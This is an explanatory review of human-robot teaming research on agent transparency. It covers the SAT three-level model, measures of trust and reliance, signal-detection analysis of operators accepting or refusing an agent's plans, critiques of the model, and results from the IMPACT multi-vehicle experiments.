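# Situation-awareness-based agent transparency in human-robot teaming experiments

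## How people rely on robots they supervise, and how reliance is measured

Agent transparency is how well an interface lets a person understand what a robot, or the software that plans for one, is trying to do, how it reasons, how well it performs and what it will do next. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) gave roughly this definition in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, and proposed that a display should show the agent's present actions, its reasons and the outcomes it predicts. Researchers have since run experiments in which people supervise simulated robots with varying amounts of this information on the screen. People who see more of it may become better at telling the agent's good advice from its bad advice. They may also simply agree with the agent more often, and the two effects can look alike in the results.

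*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes a typical task, in which one person supervises several uncrewed vehicles. The person monitors the vehicles' positions and status and reads intelligence messages, only some of which matter. When a mission arrives, a planning agent proposes two plans and recommends one. The person compares the plans on speed, sensor coverage and vehicle capabilities, then accepts or rejects the recommendation, which is sometimes wrong.

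The agent in such a task is the robot itself or the software that plans for one or more robots. It can run for long stretches without human intervention, sense its surroundings and react to them. The operator supervises the agent and can accept, reject or override its proposals. In this arrangement, called supervisory control, the human monitors the agent, receives feedback and gives the next commands. Armed forces want supervisory control because it lets one operator look after many vehicles. Bhaskara notes that it also puts a heavier load on the operator's attention, and the need for monitoring grows as the automation takes on more of the work.

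### Trust, reliance and complacency

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the person is uncertain and could be harmed if the agent fails. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the agent's advice or actions stand. People tend to rely on automation they trust, but an operator who trusts an agent may still not rely on it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance.

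Chen and colleagues distinguish reliance from compliance. In their usage, an operator who consults only the agent, and no outside source such as an intelligence report, shows high reliance, while compliance means carrying out what the agent suggests. An operator can therefore be high on one and low on the other. Tasks in which operators accept or reject the agent's suggestions measure compliance in this sense, although other researchers usually call it reliance.

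The standard terms for getting reliance wrong come from Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, and a common cause is too many false alarms. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

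Trust is calibrated when it matches what the agent can do. Overtrust exceeds the agent's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Lee and See also describe the resolution of trust, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Resolution matters a good deal when advice is usually right. For example, an operator who learns that an agent is right four times in five might accept four in five of its recommendations at random. The operator's reliance would match the agent's reliability on average, but the operator would still accept 16 of every 20 wrong recommendations.

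Complacency means accepting what an automated system does or advises without adequate checking. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the empirical studies, reports that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Complacency overlaps with misuse, but an operator who studies a wrong plan carefully and still accepts it has misused the automation without being complacent. Accepting a correct plan without reading it is also complacency, but it does not show up in error counts.

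### Situation awareness and the questions that measure it

To check an agent's advice, a person has to know what is going on. Human-factors researchers call this situation awareness, and most of them use the three-level account in Endsley's *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Human Decision Making* (1994). Level 1 is perceiving the relevant elements of the environment, as when a pilot notices three aircraft and their positions and speeds. Level 2 is understanding what those elements mean together, given one's goals. From three enemy aircraft flying close together in a certain place, the pilot might infer something about their objectives. Level 3 is projecting what will happen next, for instance that the aircraft are likely to attack in a particular way. Each level builds on the one before, and a novice may perceive everything an expert does and still not understand what it means.

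Endsley separates errors of awareness from errors of decision. When the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, the reports suggest that they chose a course of action that fitted a hostile aircraft. Their mistake was to believe the aircraft hostile. An operator who accepts a bad plan may likewise have reasoned well from a wrong picture of the mission. (The three levels of displayed information in the Army model borrow Endsley's structure, but they describe what is on the screen and not what is in the operator's head.)

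The easiest way to measure situation awareness is to ask people to rate their own. Endsley was critical of this method because operators do not know what they have missed, and their ratings after a mission depend on how well it went, whether that was due to awareness or luck. She suspected that these ratings mostly reflect how confident operators feel.

Her alternative, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), tests operators with factual questions. The experimenter freezes the simulation at a random moment and blanks the displays. The operator then answers questions covering all three levels of situation awareness, such as the altitude of a given aircraft, and the experimenter compares the answers with the simulator's record. Because the questions cover nearly everything the operator should be paying attention to, operators can't prepare by watching a single dial.

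With this method, people might forget during the freeze, and the interruption might change how they perform afterwards. Endsley tested both possibilities with former military fighter pilots. Twelve pilots answered questions in random order after each freeze. Their errors on the ten questions she could score objectively did not increase with delay, even after five or six minutes. In another study, 25 pilots flew missions with one to three freezes of half a minute to two minutes each. Their kills and losses did not differ significantly from those in 30 uninterrupted missions. A few dozen missions may be too few to detect a modest effect, and Endsley viewed the result with some caution.

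Other experimenters ask their questions during the task. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, had participants guide a convoy and sent them 18 questions per mission, six for each level, framed as requests for information from "command". This is realistic, since soldiers do answer such requests, but it is open to Endsley's objection that questions during a task add to the operator's work and draw attention to the information the experimenter cares about. All the display groups face the same questions, so comparisons between them remain partly valid, but the absolute scores deserve less weight. Scores from different experiments are even harder to compare. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, report that operational testing has no single standardised method or metric for situation awareness.

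### Right and wrong advice, accepted and overridden

The purpose of situation awareness is to help the operator make a good decision about each of the agent's recommendations. Chen and colleagues classify these decisions by whether the agent is right and how the operator responds.

| Agent's advice | Operator's response | Type of use | Trust it implies | Signal-detection term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
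| Right | Accepts | Proper use | Calibrated trust | Hit |
| Right | Overrides or wrongly adjusts | Disuse | Distrust | Miss |
| Wrong | Overrides and corrects | Proper disuse | Calibrated trust | Correct rejection |
| Wrong | Accepts | Misuse | Overtrust | False alarm |
| Wrong | Overrides, but adjusts wrongly | Error | Error | Error |

The last row applies only when operators can amend a plan. If they must choose between two plans and one is best, rejecting the wrong plan is the same as choosing the right one, so four outcomes remain.

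The column on trust is less certain than the columns on behaviour because it infers an attitude from a single act. Lee and See distinguish the two, so an operator might accept a wrong plan out of haste, or after misreading a map, without trusting the agent too much. The columns on behaviour also give a clear standard for a transparent interface. As Chen and colleagues state it, operators should accept the agent's advice at a high rate when it is right and override it at a high rate when it is wrong.

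The terms in the final column come from signal detection theory. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe it as applicable to any area of psychology where people must distinguish between two types of stimuli. Here the "signal" is a correct recommendation, so a false alarm means that the operator accepted wrong advice, not that an alarm sounded on the console.

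### Sensitivity and bias

Under the theory, each recommendation gives the operator some impression of how good it is. Right recommendations look better on average than wrong ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The operator accepts any recommendation that looks better than a certain threshold. Adding information to the display may shrink the overlap, move the threshold, or both.

Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart the two sets of impressions lie. A teaching handout from the University of Birmingham gives the usual formula:

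d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of correct recommendations the operator accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of incorrect ones the operator accepts. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means the operator accepts correct and incorrect advice equally often.

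Response bias, written c, measures where the threshold lies:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A c of zero means no leaning either way. A negative c means that the operator leans towards agreement.

An invented example shows why both measures are necessary. An agent makes 80 right recommendations and 20 wrong ones. With a sparse display, an operator accepts 70 of the right recommendations and 8 of the wrong ones. The hit rate is 0.875 and the false-alarm rate 0.40, with z values of about 1.15 and −0.25, so d′ is about 1.40 and c about −0.45. With a fuller display, the operator accepts 76 of the right recommendations and 11 of the wrong ones.

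| Invented example | Sparse display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 8 | 11 |
| Wrong advice refused (of 20) | 12 | 9 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 82 | 85 |
| d′ | 1.40 | 1.52 |
| c | −0.45 | −0.89 |

The operator makes three more correct decisions in total but catches three fewer of the agent's errors. Sensitivity improves slightly, while response bias (c) roughly doubles in the direction of agreeing with the agent.

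Most of the gain in accuracy could come simply from agreeing more readily. Suppose the operator kept the sparse display's d′ of 1.40 but moved the threshold to the best place for an agent that is right 80% of the time. On the standard assumption that both sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal spread, the operator would make about 84 correct decisions without judging plans any better. Leaning towards agreement is sensible when advice is mostly right and the two kinds of error are equally serious.

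But the two kinds of error may well do different amounts of harm. The fuller display prevents six refusals of good advice and adds three acceptances of bad advice, so it is better only if a wrong acceptance does less than twice the harm of a wrong refusal. Rejecting a good route might delay a convoy by some minutes, while accepting a bad one might lose it a vehicle. The gain also depends on how often the agent is right. If right and wrong advice were equally common, the operator's accuracy would fall from about 74% with the sparse display to 70% with the fuller one, according to the Birmingham handout's formula for percent correct, 0.5 + (hit rate − false-alarm rate)/2.

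None of this is visible from total accuracy or the hit rate alone. To compare displays, researchers need both the rate at which operators accept right advice and the rate at which they refuse wrong advice. The rate for wrong advice is usually less precise, because experimenters tend to make their agents right more often than wrong. With 20 wrong recommendations, each decision moves the rate by five percentage points, and with six it moves it by almost 17. The standard error of d′ for the one operator in the example is about 0.35, so a difference of 0.12 would not be meaningful unless it held up across many people. If an operator catches every error, the false-alarm rate is zero and its z is infinite, so analysts have to adjust the rate slightly before they can calculate d′.

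### Workload, decision time and rated trust

A fuller display gives the operator more to read, and Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with the amount of information unless the agent took over some of the mental calculation. The usual measure of workload is the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Wright and colleagues also had participants compare the scales in pairs to show which mattered most, and used the answers to weight the total. Participants filled in the questionnaire once, after three missions of about half an hour each, so the rating could easily miss a brief overload at the moment of decision.

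Eye tracking records gaze continuously. Wright and colleagues sampled participants' eyes 120 times a second and averaged the number of fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one point), fixation length, and pupil diameter over the missions. Pupils tend to widen as mental workload rises, but they also react to changes in lighting. Longer fixations generally accompany deeper processing, but in vigilance studies they can also indicate daydreaming. Endsley points out that an eye tracker records where people look but does not show whether they have taken anything in.

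Decision time is the time between the agent's alert and the operator's choice. More information should take longer to consider, so Wright and colleagues treated unexpectedly quick decisions, along with the number of wrong routes participants accepted, as possible signs of complacency. The inference from decision time is reasonable but weak, because a well-designed display might also speed up decisions by making them easier. Only the accuracy of the decisions can distinguish between the two explanations.

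Experimenters mostly measure trust with questionnaires. The survey in Wright and colleagues' study had 20 items on a seven-point scale. Twelve were about trust, with statements such as "I can trust the RoboLeader system" (RoboLeader was the agent), so trust scores could range from 12 to 84. Participants again answered after all three missions.

A rise in trust scores does not by itself show that transparency has succeeded, though researchers sometimes present it that way. Calibration depends on how well a person's trust matches the agent's capability, and a questionnaire measures only the trust. Wright and colleagues' agent was right 66% of the time, but no point on a trust scale from 12 to 84 corresponds to that reliability, so a move from 50 to 60 could bring people closer to calibrated trust or lead them to trust the agent too much. Chen and colleagues said explicitly that they did not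 expect trust to rise with transparency, since a person who sees more of an unreliable agent ought to trust it less. Ratings are informative about calibration when an experimenter varies the agent's reliability and the ratings both rise and fall with it. When reliability is fixed, operators' responses to wrong recommendations are better evidence.

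## The three-level transparency model

Designers who want operators to accept right advice and refuse wrong advice must decide what information to display. In a 2014 report, Chen and colleagues sorted this information into three levels, which they called the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model. In *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Chen (2021) later phrased the levels as questions: what is going on and what the agent is trying to achieve (Level 1), why the agent is doing it (Level 2), and what the operator should expect to happen (Level 3).

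Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. For example, a map might show the proposed route as a dashed line that turns solid once the operator confirms the plan.

Level 2 covers the agent's reasoning and the constraints on its plan, such as fuel, terrain, risk and trade-offs between alternatives. An operator may wonder, for instance, why the agent passed over the vehicle closest to a target. In one design in the 2014 report, a vehicle's icon is larger the sooner the vehicle could arrive, and the icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the task. The operator can then see at a glance that the closest vehicle lacks the right equipment.

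Level 3 covers the outcomes the agent projects, how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain those projections are. It also includes the agent's limitations, such as its likelihood of error. Experimenters have often made uncertainty information (U) a separate condition, although the model places it in Level 3.

The boundaries between the levels are a little loose. Chen and colleagues list the agent's past performance under both Level 2 and Level 3, so two designers could follow the model and assign the same record to different levels.

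### Where the levels came from

The model's three levels follow, in order, Endsley's steps of perception, comprehension and projection. Endsley was concerned with everything a person needs to know about the environment, which Chen and colleagues narrowed to the agent's task, its logic and the results it predicts.

A second source for the model was the beliefs-desires-intentions framework, which Rao and Georgeff published in 1995 to describe rational agents. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, desires are the goals it could pursue, and intentions are the goals it has committed to. Bhaskara explains that the agent first updates its beliefs from perception, messages and inference, then selects a goal and carries out a plan.

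*Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) places desires and intentions at Level 1 and beliefs at Level 2. The operator therefore sees what the agent wants and intends to do before seeing the beliefs behind it. This is convenient when the operator has to respond to a proposal, but a Level 1 display can hide a false belief, for example about the weather.

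The third source was Lee and See's account of trust in automation, which bases trust on purpose, process and performance. Purpose is what the designer built the system to do, process is how its algorithms work and whether they suit the situation, and performance is how reliable and capable it is. For an uncrewed vehicle, the operator might need to know that it is looking for threats along a route, that it can identify them only within a certain distance, and that it is unreliable in some terrain. Lee proposed in 2012 that displays should show all three, along with their history, simplified so as not to overwhelm the operator. Cha and colleagues list purpose under both Level 1 and Level 2, and put current performance in Level 1 but its history in Level 3, so the three categories do not correspond neatly to the three SAT levels.

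### One plan shown at every level

IMPACT, a project funded by the US Department of Defense, developed an interface that let one operator supervise several uncrewed air, ground and sea vehicles. Researchers simplified it for experiments with university students. In one mission, the vehicles must search for a man, and the agent recommends Plan A, which uses an aircraft called Hawk and a ground vehicle called Panther. The table combines Bhaskara's record of the wording with Cha and colleagues' description of the graphics.

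| Information | Wording or content | Graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Plan A, with Hawk and Panther | A map of each plan and its vehicles |
| Level 2 | "Hawk is the fastest UAV"; Panther can avoid pedestrians; both are good for searches with poor visibility | Larger icons for faster vehicles |
| Level 3 | "It is expected that Hawk will arrive the quickest"; Panther will move quickly on the base road | Each vehicle's time from its goal |
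| Uncertainty | "It is uncertain how long the search will take"; the agent assumes a quick find | Fainter icons for vehicles with uncertain capabilities or times |

A separate panel compares Plan A with Plan B on time, sensor coverage, fuel and general capability. Each factor has a vertical scale with one circle per plan, and a higher circle means a better result. The scales run from left to right in order of importance to the agent, and less important factors have narrower scales. The order and width of the scales are Level 2 information, and the heights of the circles are Level 3. A hollow circle marks uncertainty.

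With Level 1 alone, the operator has to work out whether Hawk and Panther are a good choice. Level 2 adds premises that the operator can check. If an intelligence message reported that Hawk had engine trouble, the operator could see that the recommendation depended on a speed Hawk no longer had. The uncertainty line is useful in the same way, because a message that the man was hiding would undermine the assumption that he would be found quickly. The Level 3 line adds less, because Level 2 already nearly implies that the fastest aircraft will arrive first, unless it has further to go.

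In these cases, the display helps the operator catch an error because the operator knows something the agent does not. The IMPACT experimenters built their task around this situation. According to Cha and colleagues, intelligence and weather reports unknown to the agent made Plan B the better choice in three-eighths of the trials. Bhaskara adds that in the first experiment the information supporting the agent's recommendation was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. A display of false reasons could instead give the operator more grounds for agreeing with a bad plan.

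### What Chen and colleagues predicted

Chen and colleagues expected suitable information to help operators understand how reliable the agent is. Operators' trust would then be better calibrated, so they would make better decisions about when to use the agent's advice, and performance would improve. The most important prediction is that operators will accept more of the right recommendations and reject more of the wrong ones, so sensitivity (d′) should rise. If operators only became more likely to agree with the agent, which is a shift in response bias (c), the prediction would not be supported.

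Operators' trust should match the agent's reliability rather than simply increase. If that reliability is fixed, whether trust rises or falls depends on what operators believed beforehand. Those who trust the agent too much at first should end up trusting it less.

Having more to read should increase the operator's workload, but the agent's projections could offset part of the increase, as could graphics that show an answer at a glance. One design in the 2014 report shows a vehicle's fuel capacity as a grid of blocks, with different colours for the fuel that successive plans will use and a red line at the level where the vehicle must refuel. The operator can see whether a new plan crosses the line without subtracting.

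This prediction is hard to refute because it fits both a rise in workload, which the extra reading would explain, and no change, which could mean that other effects offset the reading. NASA-TLX scores therefore provide little evidence for or against the model unless the designer says beforehand how large each effect should be.

Uncertainty is particularly difficult to display because people misjudge probabilities near 0 and 1. An increase from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but it raises the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues suggested using ranges or graphics instead of single numbers. They also recommended that military displays present the chance of success rather than the chance of failure, since people tend to take greater risks to avoid a loss. However, operators who see only chances of success may find it harder to notice how a bad plan could go wrong, and so to reject it.

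### Leaving out a level

According to Chen and colleagues, the levels of the SAT model need not build on one another as Endsley's do. When time is short, an operator might need only the proposed action (Level 1) and its projected outcome (Level 3). Chen, Lakhmani, Stowers and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, went further and called the levels "independent".

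An operator can understand a robot's proposed route (Level 1) without knowing the reasons for it (Level 2), but a forecast of success (Level 3) means little without the plan it refers to.

Bhaskara noted in 2017 that no one had tested Levels 1 and 3 together without Level 2. Leaving out Level 2 would save reading time, but it would also remove the premises that allowed the operator in the Hawk example to catch a mistake. The operator would see a plan and a favourable forecast, with little to check either against. Chen acknowledged in 2021 that Level 3 information may lead people to trust an unreliable agent too much. Combining only Levels 1 and 3 is therefore safest when the forecasts are dependable or the operator has another way to check them.

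### Lyons's model and communication in both directions

A year before the SAT report, *Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) proposed a broader, two-part scheme for the US Air Force's research office. Robot-to-human transparency concerns what the robot conveys about itself and its surroundings, and robot-of-human transparency concerns what it conveys about its understanding of the people it works with.

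The first half has four parts, which Lyons calls models:

- The intentional model covers why the robot exists and how it will generally behave towards people, including whether it might override an order.
- The task model covers its current goals, progress, capabilities and errors. A rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time looks normal if the operator knows it is checking a victim for signs of life. It looks faulty if the operator thinks it is returning to base.
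- The analytical model covers how it makes decisions. If it locates emergencies by combining satellite images with data from ground sensors, an operator who knows this can take more control when the sensors are compromised.
- The environment model covers its picture of the terrain, weather, threats and time limits.

The other half has two parts. The teamwork model covers who is responsible for which task and how much autonomy the robot currently has. The human state model covers the robot's estimate of the operator's workload, emotions and fatigue. For example, a robot that detected an overloaded operator might recommend taking on more work.

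Lyons's task model roughly matches Level 1 of the SAT model, and his analytical and environment models roughly match Level 2. He has no separate category for projected outcomes, though his task model includes warnings, such as one that sensors will work poorly in mountains. The 2014 SAT model has no counterpart to his human state model.

Lyons also saw training as a way to provide transparency. Operators who learn a robot's purpose and analytical principles before a mission do not need to read about them during it. He advised caution about studies in which novices use a robot briefly, because understanding it deeply could change how people rely on it. His caution applies to the IMPACT experiments, whose student participants had to get most of their understanding from the screen.

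In 2018 Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues added teamwork to the SAT model, drawing on Lyons, and made communication two-way. The agent still displays its goals, reasoning and projections, but the operator can now respond by changing the plan, questioning the reasoning or correcting the forecast. For example, if an agent shows that it has planned around three constraints, an operator with an intelligence report that makes one of them irrelevant can tell the agent to ignore that constraint and plan again.

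They named the new version the Dynamic SAT model because goals, reasoning and projections affect one another as a mission unfolds. In their example, a vehicle has to visit a tree and then a sign. Choosing the tree determines which obstacles matter and what the vehicle predicts. On the way to the sign, it gets stuck in mud. Its prediction has failed, so it adopts a new goal of freeing itself, which changes its reasoning and predictions. The levels are therefore independent only in that a designer can choose which of them to display.

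The extension was partly a response to a convoy experiment in which operators who received the most reasoning information were nearly as complacent as those who received none. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues hoped that operators who could tell the agent what they needed would get the benefits of transparency without too much information, but they had not yet tested this. The approach also depends on operators asking for what they need, which complacent operators are probably the least likely to do.

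The same paper cites a 1997 study of flight planning by Smith, McCoy and Layton. Of the participants who saw a poor recommendation from the system before exploring the options themselves, 36% chose it. The timing of a recommendation may therefore matter as well as its explanation. Neither version of the SAT model specifies when the agent should present its recommendation.

### Kind and quantity of information

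To find out whether a particular level helps, an experimenter has to vary it separately from everything else. Most experimenters have instead added the levels in order. The first IMPACT experiment compared Level 1, Levels 1 and 2, and all three levels. The second began with Levels 1 and 2, then added projections, then uncertainty. An experiment with a robot that accompanies an infantry squad tested all four steps, from Level 1 alone to all three levels with uncertainty. As Bhaskara points out, the amount of information on the screen rises with the level.

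The effect of adding Level 3 information is hard to interpret. If decisions improve, the projections themselves may have helped, but operators may also have benefited from a second description of the same plan or from spending longer looking at it. A fuller display might also make the agent seem more competent, which would lead people to accept more of its advice, whether right or wrong. If decisions get worse, operators may have found the new information confusing or may just have had too much to read.

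A better experiment would cross Level 2 with Level 3, using four displays: Level 1 alone, Levels 1 and 2, Levels 1 and 3, and all three. This would show what Levels 2 and 3 each add with and without the other, and test the combination that Chen and colleagues suggested for urgent decisions. To control for the amount of information, the experimenter could match the second and third displays in length and pad the first with accurate but irrelevant details about the vehicles.

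The quality of the graphics has also varied. In the first IMPACT experiment, the pie charts for the two plans sat one above the other, so participants had to compare the plans feature by feature. For the second, the designers put both plans on shared scales and moved the explanation of uncertainty close to the relevant symbols. Cha and colleagues acknowledge that the graphics improved at the same time as the content changed. A comparison between the two experiments therefore cannot show how much of any difference is due to the content.

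The same label can refer to different content in different experiments. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe the fullest display in the first IMPACT experiment as adding projections, including uncertainty, but Bhaskara mentions only uncertainty, with lines such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". In the second experiment, Level 3 consisted of expected arrivals and the projected success of each plan. In the convoy experiments, "high transparency" meant that the agent gave the reason for its advice and also the age of its information, which is not a projection. The squad robot's Level 1 display included the strongest current influence on its reasoning, although reasoning belongs to Level 2 by definition.

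### From the display to the operator's awareness

According to Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, Level 1 information supports the operator's perception of what the agent is doing, Level 2 supports comprehension, and Level 3 supports projection. Of the five studies Bhaskara reviewed, only the one with the squad robot measured situation awareness, and its results do not fit this one-to-one pattern well.

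Adding Level 2 to Level 1 did not significantly improve participants' understanding of the robot's reasons. Their understanding was better when the display also included Level 3, though the effect was modest (eta squared = 0.061, about 6% of the variation in scores). Seeing the predicted consequences of an action may have made the reasons for it easier to grasp. Level 3 information also improved participants' ability to predict the robot's future state, as the model would suggest. Adding uncertainty information brought no further benefit.

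The projection questions were about the outcomes of the robot's own actions and reasoning, and the Level 3 display showed many of those outcomes. Participants could therefore do well by reading and remembering the forecast. Good scores on prediction do not necessarily show that participants could tell a good forecast from a bad one, which an operator needs to do when the agent is wrong.

### Objections to "seeing into" the agent

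*A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models* (Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson, 2020) compared four models that guide researchers on what information about automation to disclose, and how and when to disclose it. "Seeing into" means that the operator can observe the system's inner workings. In fields such as remote operation, transparency means almost the opposite, because a transparent technology works so smoothly that the person doing the task hardly notices it.

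*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a report on automation in nuclear plants, argues that either showing operators what automation is doing or hiding it can be right. Electronic stability control makes drivers safer by correcting a loss of traction without any explanation. On the Boeing 737 MAX, hidden flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, and pilots in two fatal accidents had no way to understand what it was doing. Before using the SAT levels, a designer therefore has to decide whether operators should see what the system is doing at all.

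Critics of the SAT model object that its conceptual foundations are weak, its content and structure are ambiguous, its claims are overstated, and the evidence for it is inconsistent. They distinguish verification (checking whether an interface embodies the model) from validation (testing whether the model predicts performance). Researchers have implemented the levels differently across interfaces, so a disappointing result could be due to either the model or the display, and a good result is just as hard to attribute. Rajabiyazdi later pooled ten studies of automation transparency in general and could not conclude that it improves task performance on average.

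Chen and colleagues can answer some of this criticism. They never recommended showing everything, adopted Lee's advice to simplify, and allowed designers to leave out a level. Cha and colleagues also give a good reason for interfaces to differ: an operator planning the defence of a base needs detailed comparisons, while a soldier who may come under fire needs to see the robot's status at a glance. This is a strong defence of the SAT model as a checklist for designers, but a less convincing one of it as a scientific theory, because if every mission calls for different content, supporters can always blame a failed prediction on the choice of content.

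The researchers have also corrected some early problems. Cha and colleagues concede that the first squad-robot experiment combined projections with uncertainty and may have obscured differences between them, and the next one separated the two. The fullest display has not always produced the best results, but this does not show that the benefits come from the kind of information rather than the amount, because extra information of any kind might help up to a point and then overwhelm people. Only an experiment that varies kind and amount separately can rule this out.

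In a 2021 summary, Chen wrote that greater transparency improves performance without increasing workload. A year earlier, Skraaning and colleagues had described the workload results as mostly weak and statistically insignificant. The two descriptions are compatible, since failing to find a significant increase does not establish that workload stayed the same.

Skraaning and colleagues also called for a baseline control condition. In a task where people accept or reject a plan, experimenters could give operators both plans with no recommendation. That would show whether people with a transparent agent choose better than people who receive no advice. Removing Level 1 would not work as a baseline, because operators cannot judge a plan they have not seen.

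## Experiments on choosing between an agent's plans for several vehicles

Researchers tested the model's main prediction most directly with IMPACT, the interface that let one operator supervise air, ground and sea vehicles. Participants chose between two plans, one of which the agent recommended. This let the experimenters count separately how often people accepted good advice and how often they refused bad advice.

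### The IMPACT task

The full project concerns the defence of a coastal military base. In *Humans and Autonomy*, Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) describe how operators respond to suspicious activity, such as an intrusion along the shore. A base defence coordinator suggests an objective, known as a "play", and a planning agent chooses the vehicles, sensors and best routes. Machine-learning software monitors progress during the mission. The operator has the final say and can adjust the agent's plan or choose a different one.

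For the experiments, the researchers cut this down to a single decision that participants made again and again. Each participant played an operator with six simulated vehicles: two aircraft, two ground vehicles and two boats. A mission went as follows:

1. The participant monitored the vehicles while four intelligence messages arrived. These were patrol reports, updates on the vehicles' status or information from the commander, and only two of the four mattered for the coming mission.
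2. The mission objective arrived.
3. The agent proposed Plan A, which it recommended, and Plan B as a back-up.
4. The participant accepted Plan A, or rejected it by choosing Plan B.

In three of every eight missions, the agent recommended Plan A when Plan B was the right choice, because it lacked information about a change in the commander's intent or some other piece of intelligence. Participants who read the messages could in principle catch every one of these errors. Ignoring the messages and always accepting Plan A would still have given the right choice in five of eight missions (62.5%), a useful baseline for the results.

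### The first experiment

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) compared three displays. Every participant used all three, in separate blocks of eight missions, and the researchers counterbalanced the 24 scenarios so that no display would get the easier missions.

The Level 1 display showed only the basic plan, such as a friendly boat searching a certain sector. The next display added the agent's reasoning in a text box and in a "sprocket", a round chart whose wedges represented factors such as speed, sensor coverage and vehicle capability. The fullest display also showed uncertainty, with transparent wedges and vehicle icons where the agent was unsure and a line of text about what it did not know. The researchers called this display Level 3, although by Bhaskara's account it added only uncertainty.

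Adding information about the agent's reasoning raised proper use by 11 percentage points, to 87%, and correct rejection by 12 points, to 67%. Adding information about uncertainty then raised correct rejection by a further 14 points, which was significant, and proper use by a further 2 points, which was not. In the table, the first two results columns come from the rates Bhaskara gives. The other three are calculated from those rates and the mix of five right recommendations to three wrong ones, using the usual formulas for sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c).

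| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice refused | All decisions correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 76% | 55% | 68% | 0.83 | −0.29 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 87% | 67% | 80% | 1.57 | −0.34 |
| Levels 1 and 2 with uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% | 2.10 | −0.17 |

With Level 1 alone, participants rejected wrong advice only slightly more than half the time. Their overall accuracy was about six points higher than if they had always accepted Plan A.

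On this task, people became better at telling the agent's good plans from its bad ones when they saw more of its reasoning. The improvement is too large to be explained by people agreeing more readily. Under standard signal-detection assumptions, an operator with the Level 1 sensitivity of 0.83 could make at most about 69% of decisions correctly, wherever they placed their threshold. Participants reached 80% when the display added reasoning and 86% when it also added uncertainty. Response bias hardly changed with the addition of reasoning and moved closer to neutral with the addition of uncertainty. The signal-detection values are approximate because they are based on the group's average rates, not on individuals' rates.

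The most interesting result is that participants given uncertainty information refused many more wrong plans but no more right ones. If the information had only made them warier, they would have refused more of both. Bhaskara's explanation is that uncertainty encouraged operators to question the recommendation. The information may also have helped them decide what to check. For example, an operator who learns that the agent cannot predict how fog will affect a vehicle's speed has a reason to reread any message about fog.

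This may limit how well the result transfers to a real system. If the stated uncertainties tended to concern the same matters as the intelligence that overturned the plan, they were in effect hints. The errors in this task came from information the agent did not have, and a working agent can flag only the gaps it is aware of. It could report uncertainty about fog, for example, but could hardly report a change of objective that the commander had not told it about.

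Each participant also saw only three wrong recommendations with each display, so a participant's rejection rate could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Showing uncertainty raised the average number of wrong plans rejected per participant from 2.0 to 2.4 out of three. An average over many people can establish a difference of that size, but a block of eight missions gives very little evidence of how a particular operator will behave.

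### Time, workload and trust in the first experiment

Participants took about as long to decide with each display, and their NASA-TLX workload scores did not differ significantly. Mercado and colleagues also found no increase in their objective measures of workload. They concluded that the benefits of transparency came without the extra workload and slower responses that had accompanied better performance in earlier research.

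Participants did not take noticeably longer to decide with fuller displays, so extra time is unlikely to account for much of the gain in accuracy. They may have used the time differently, reading the agent's reasons instead of trying to work them out.

The researchers measured trust with a 16-item questionnaire that asks how far people trust an automated system to gather information, analyse it, suggest decisions and carry out actions. They examined only the answers about analysing information and suggesting decisions. Trust in the agent's analysis did not differ between displays, which Mercado and colleagues had expected because the supporting information was always accurate. Trust in the decisions it suggested was higher with the fullest display than with Level 1. Trust with the display that showed reasoning but not uncertainty fell in between and did not differ significantly from either.

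The agent's decisions were wrong equally often with every display, so its performance gave participants no reason to trust its decisions more with the fullest one. Participants refused the most wrong advice with that display, which suggests that their higher trust ratings for it did not reflect overtrust. They may have been rating how useful the agent was to work with, and an agent that reports its uncertainty is easier to use well even if it errs just as often. The trust comparison is also weaker than the accuracy comparison. The researchers analysed trust only after the first block, when each participant had seen just one display, so they were comparing different people's ratings. For accuracy, they could compare each participant's results across displays.

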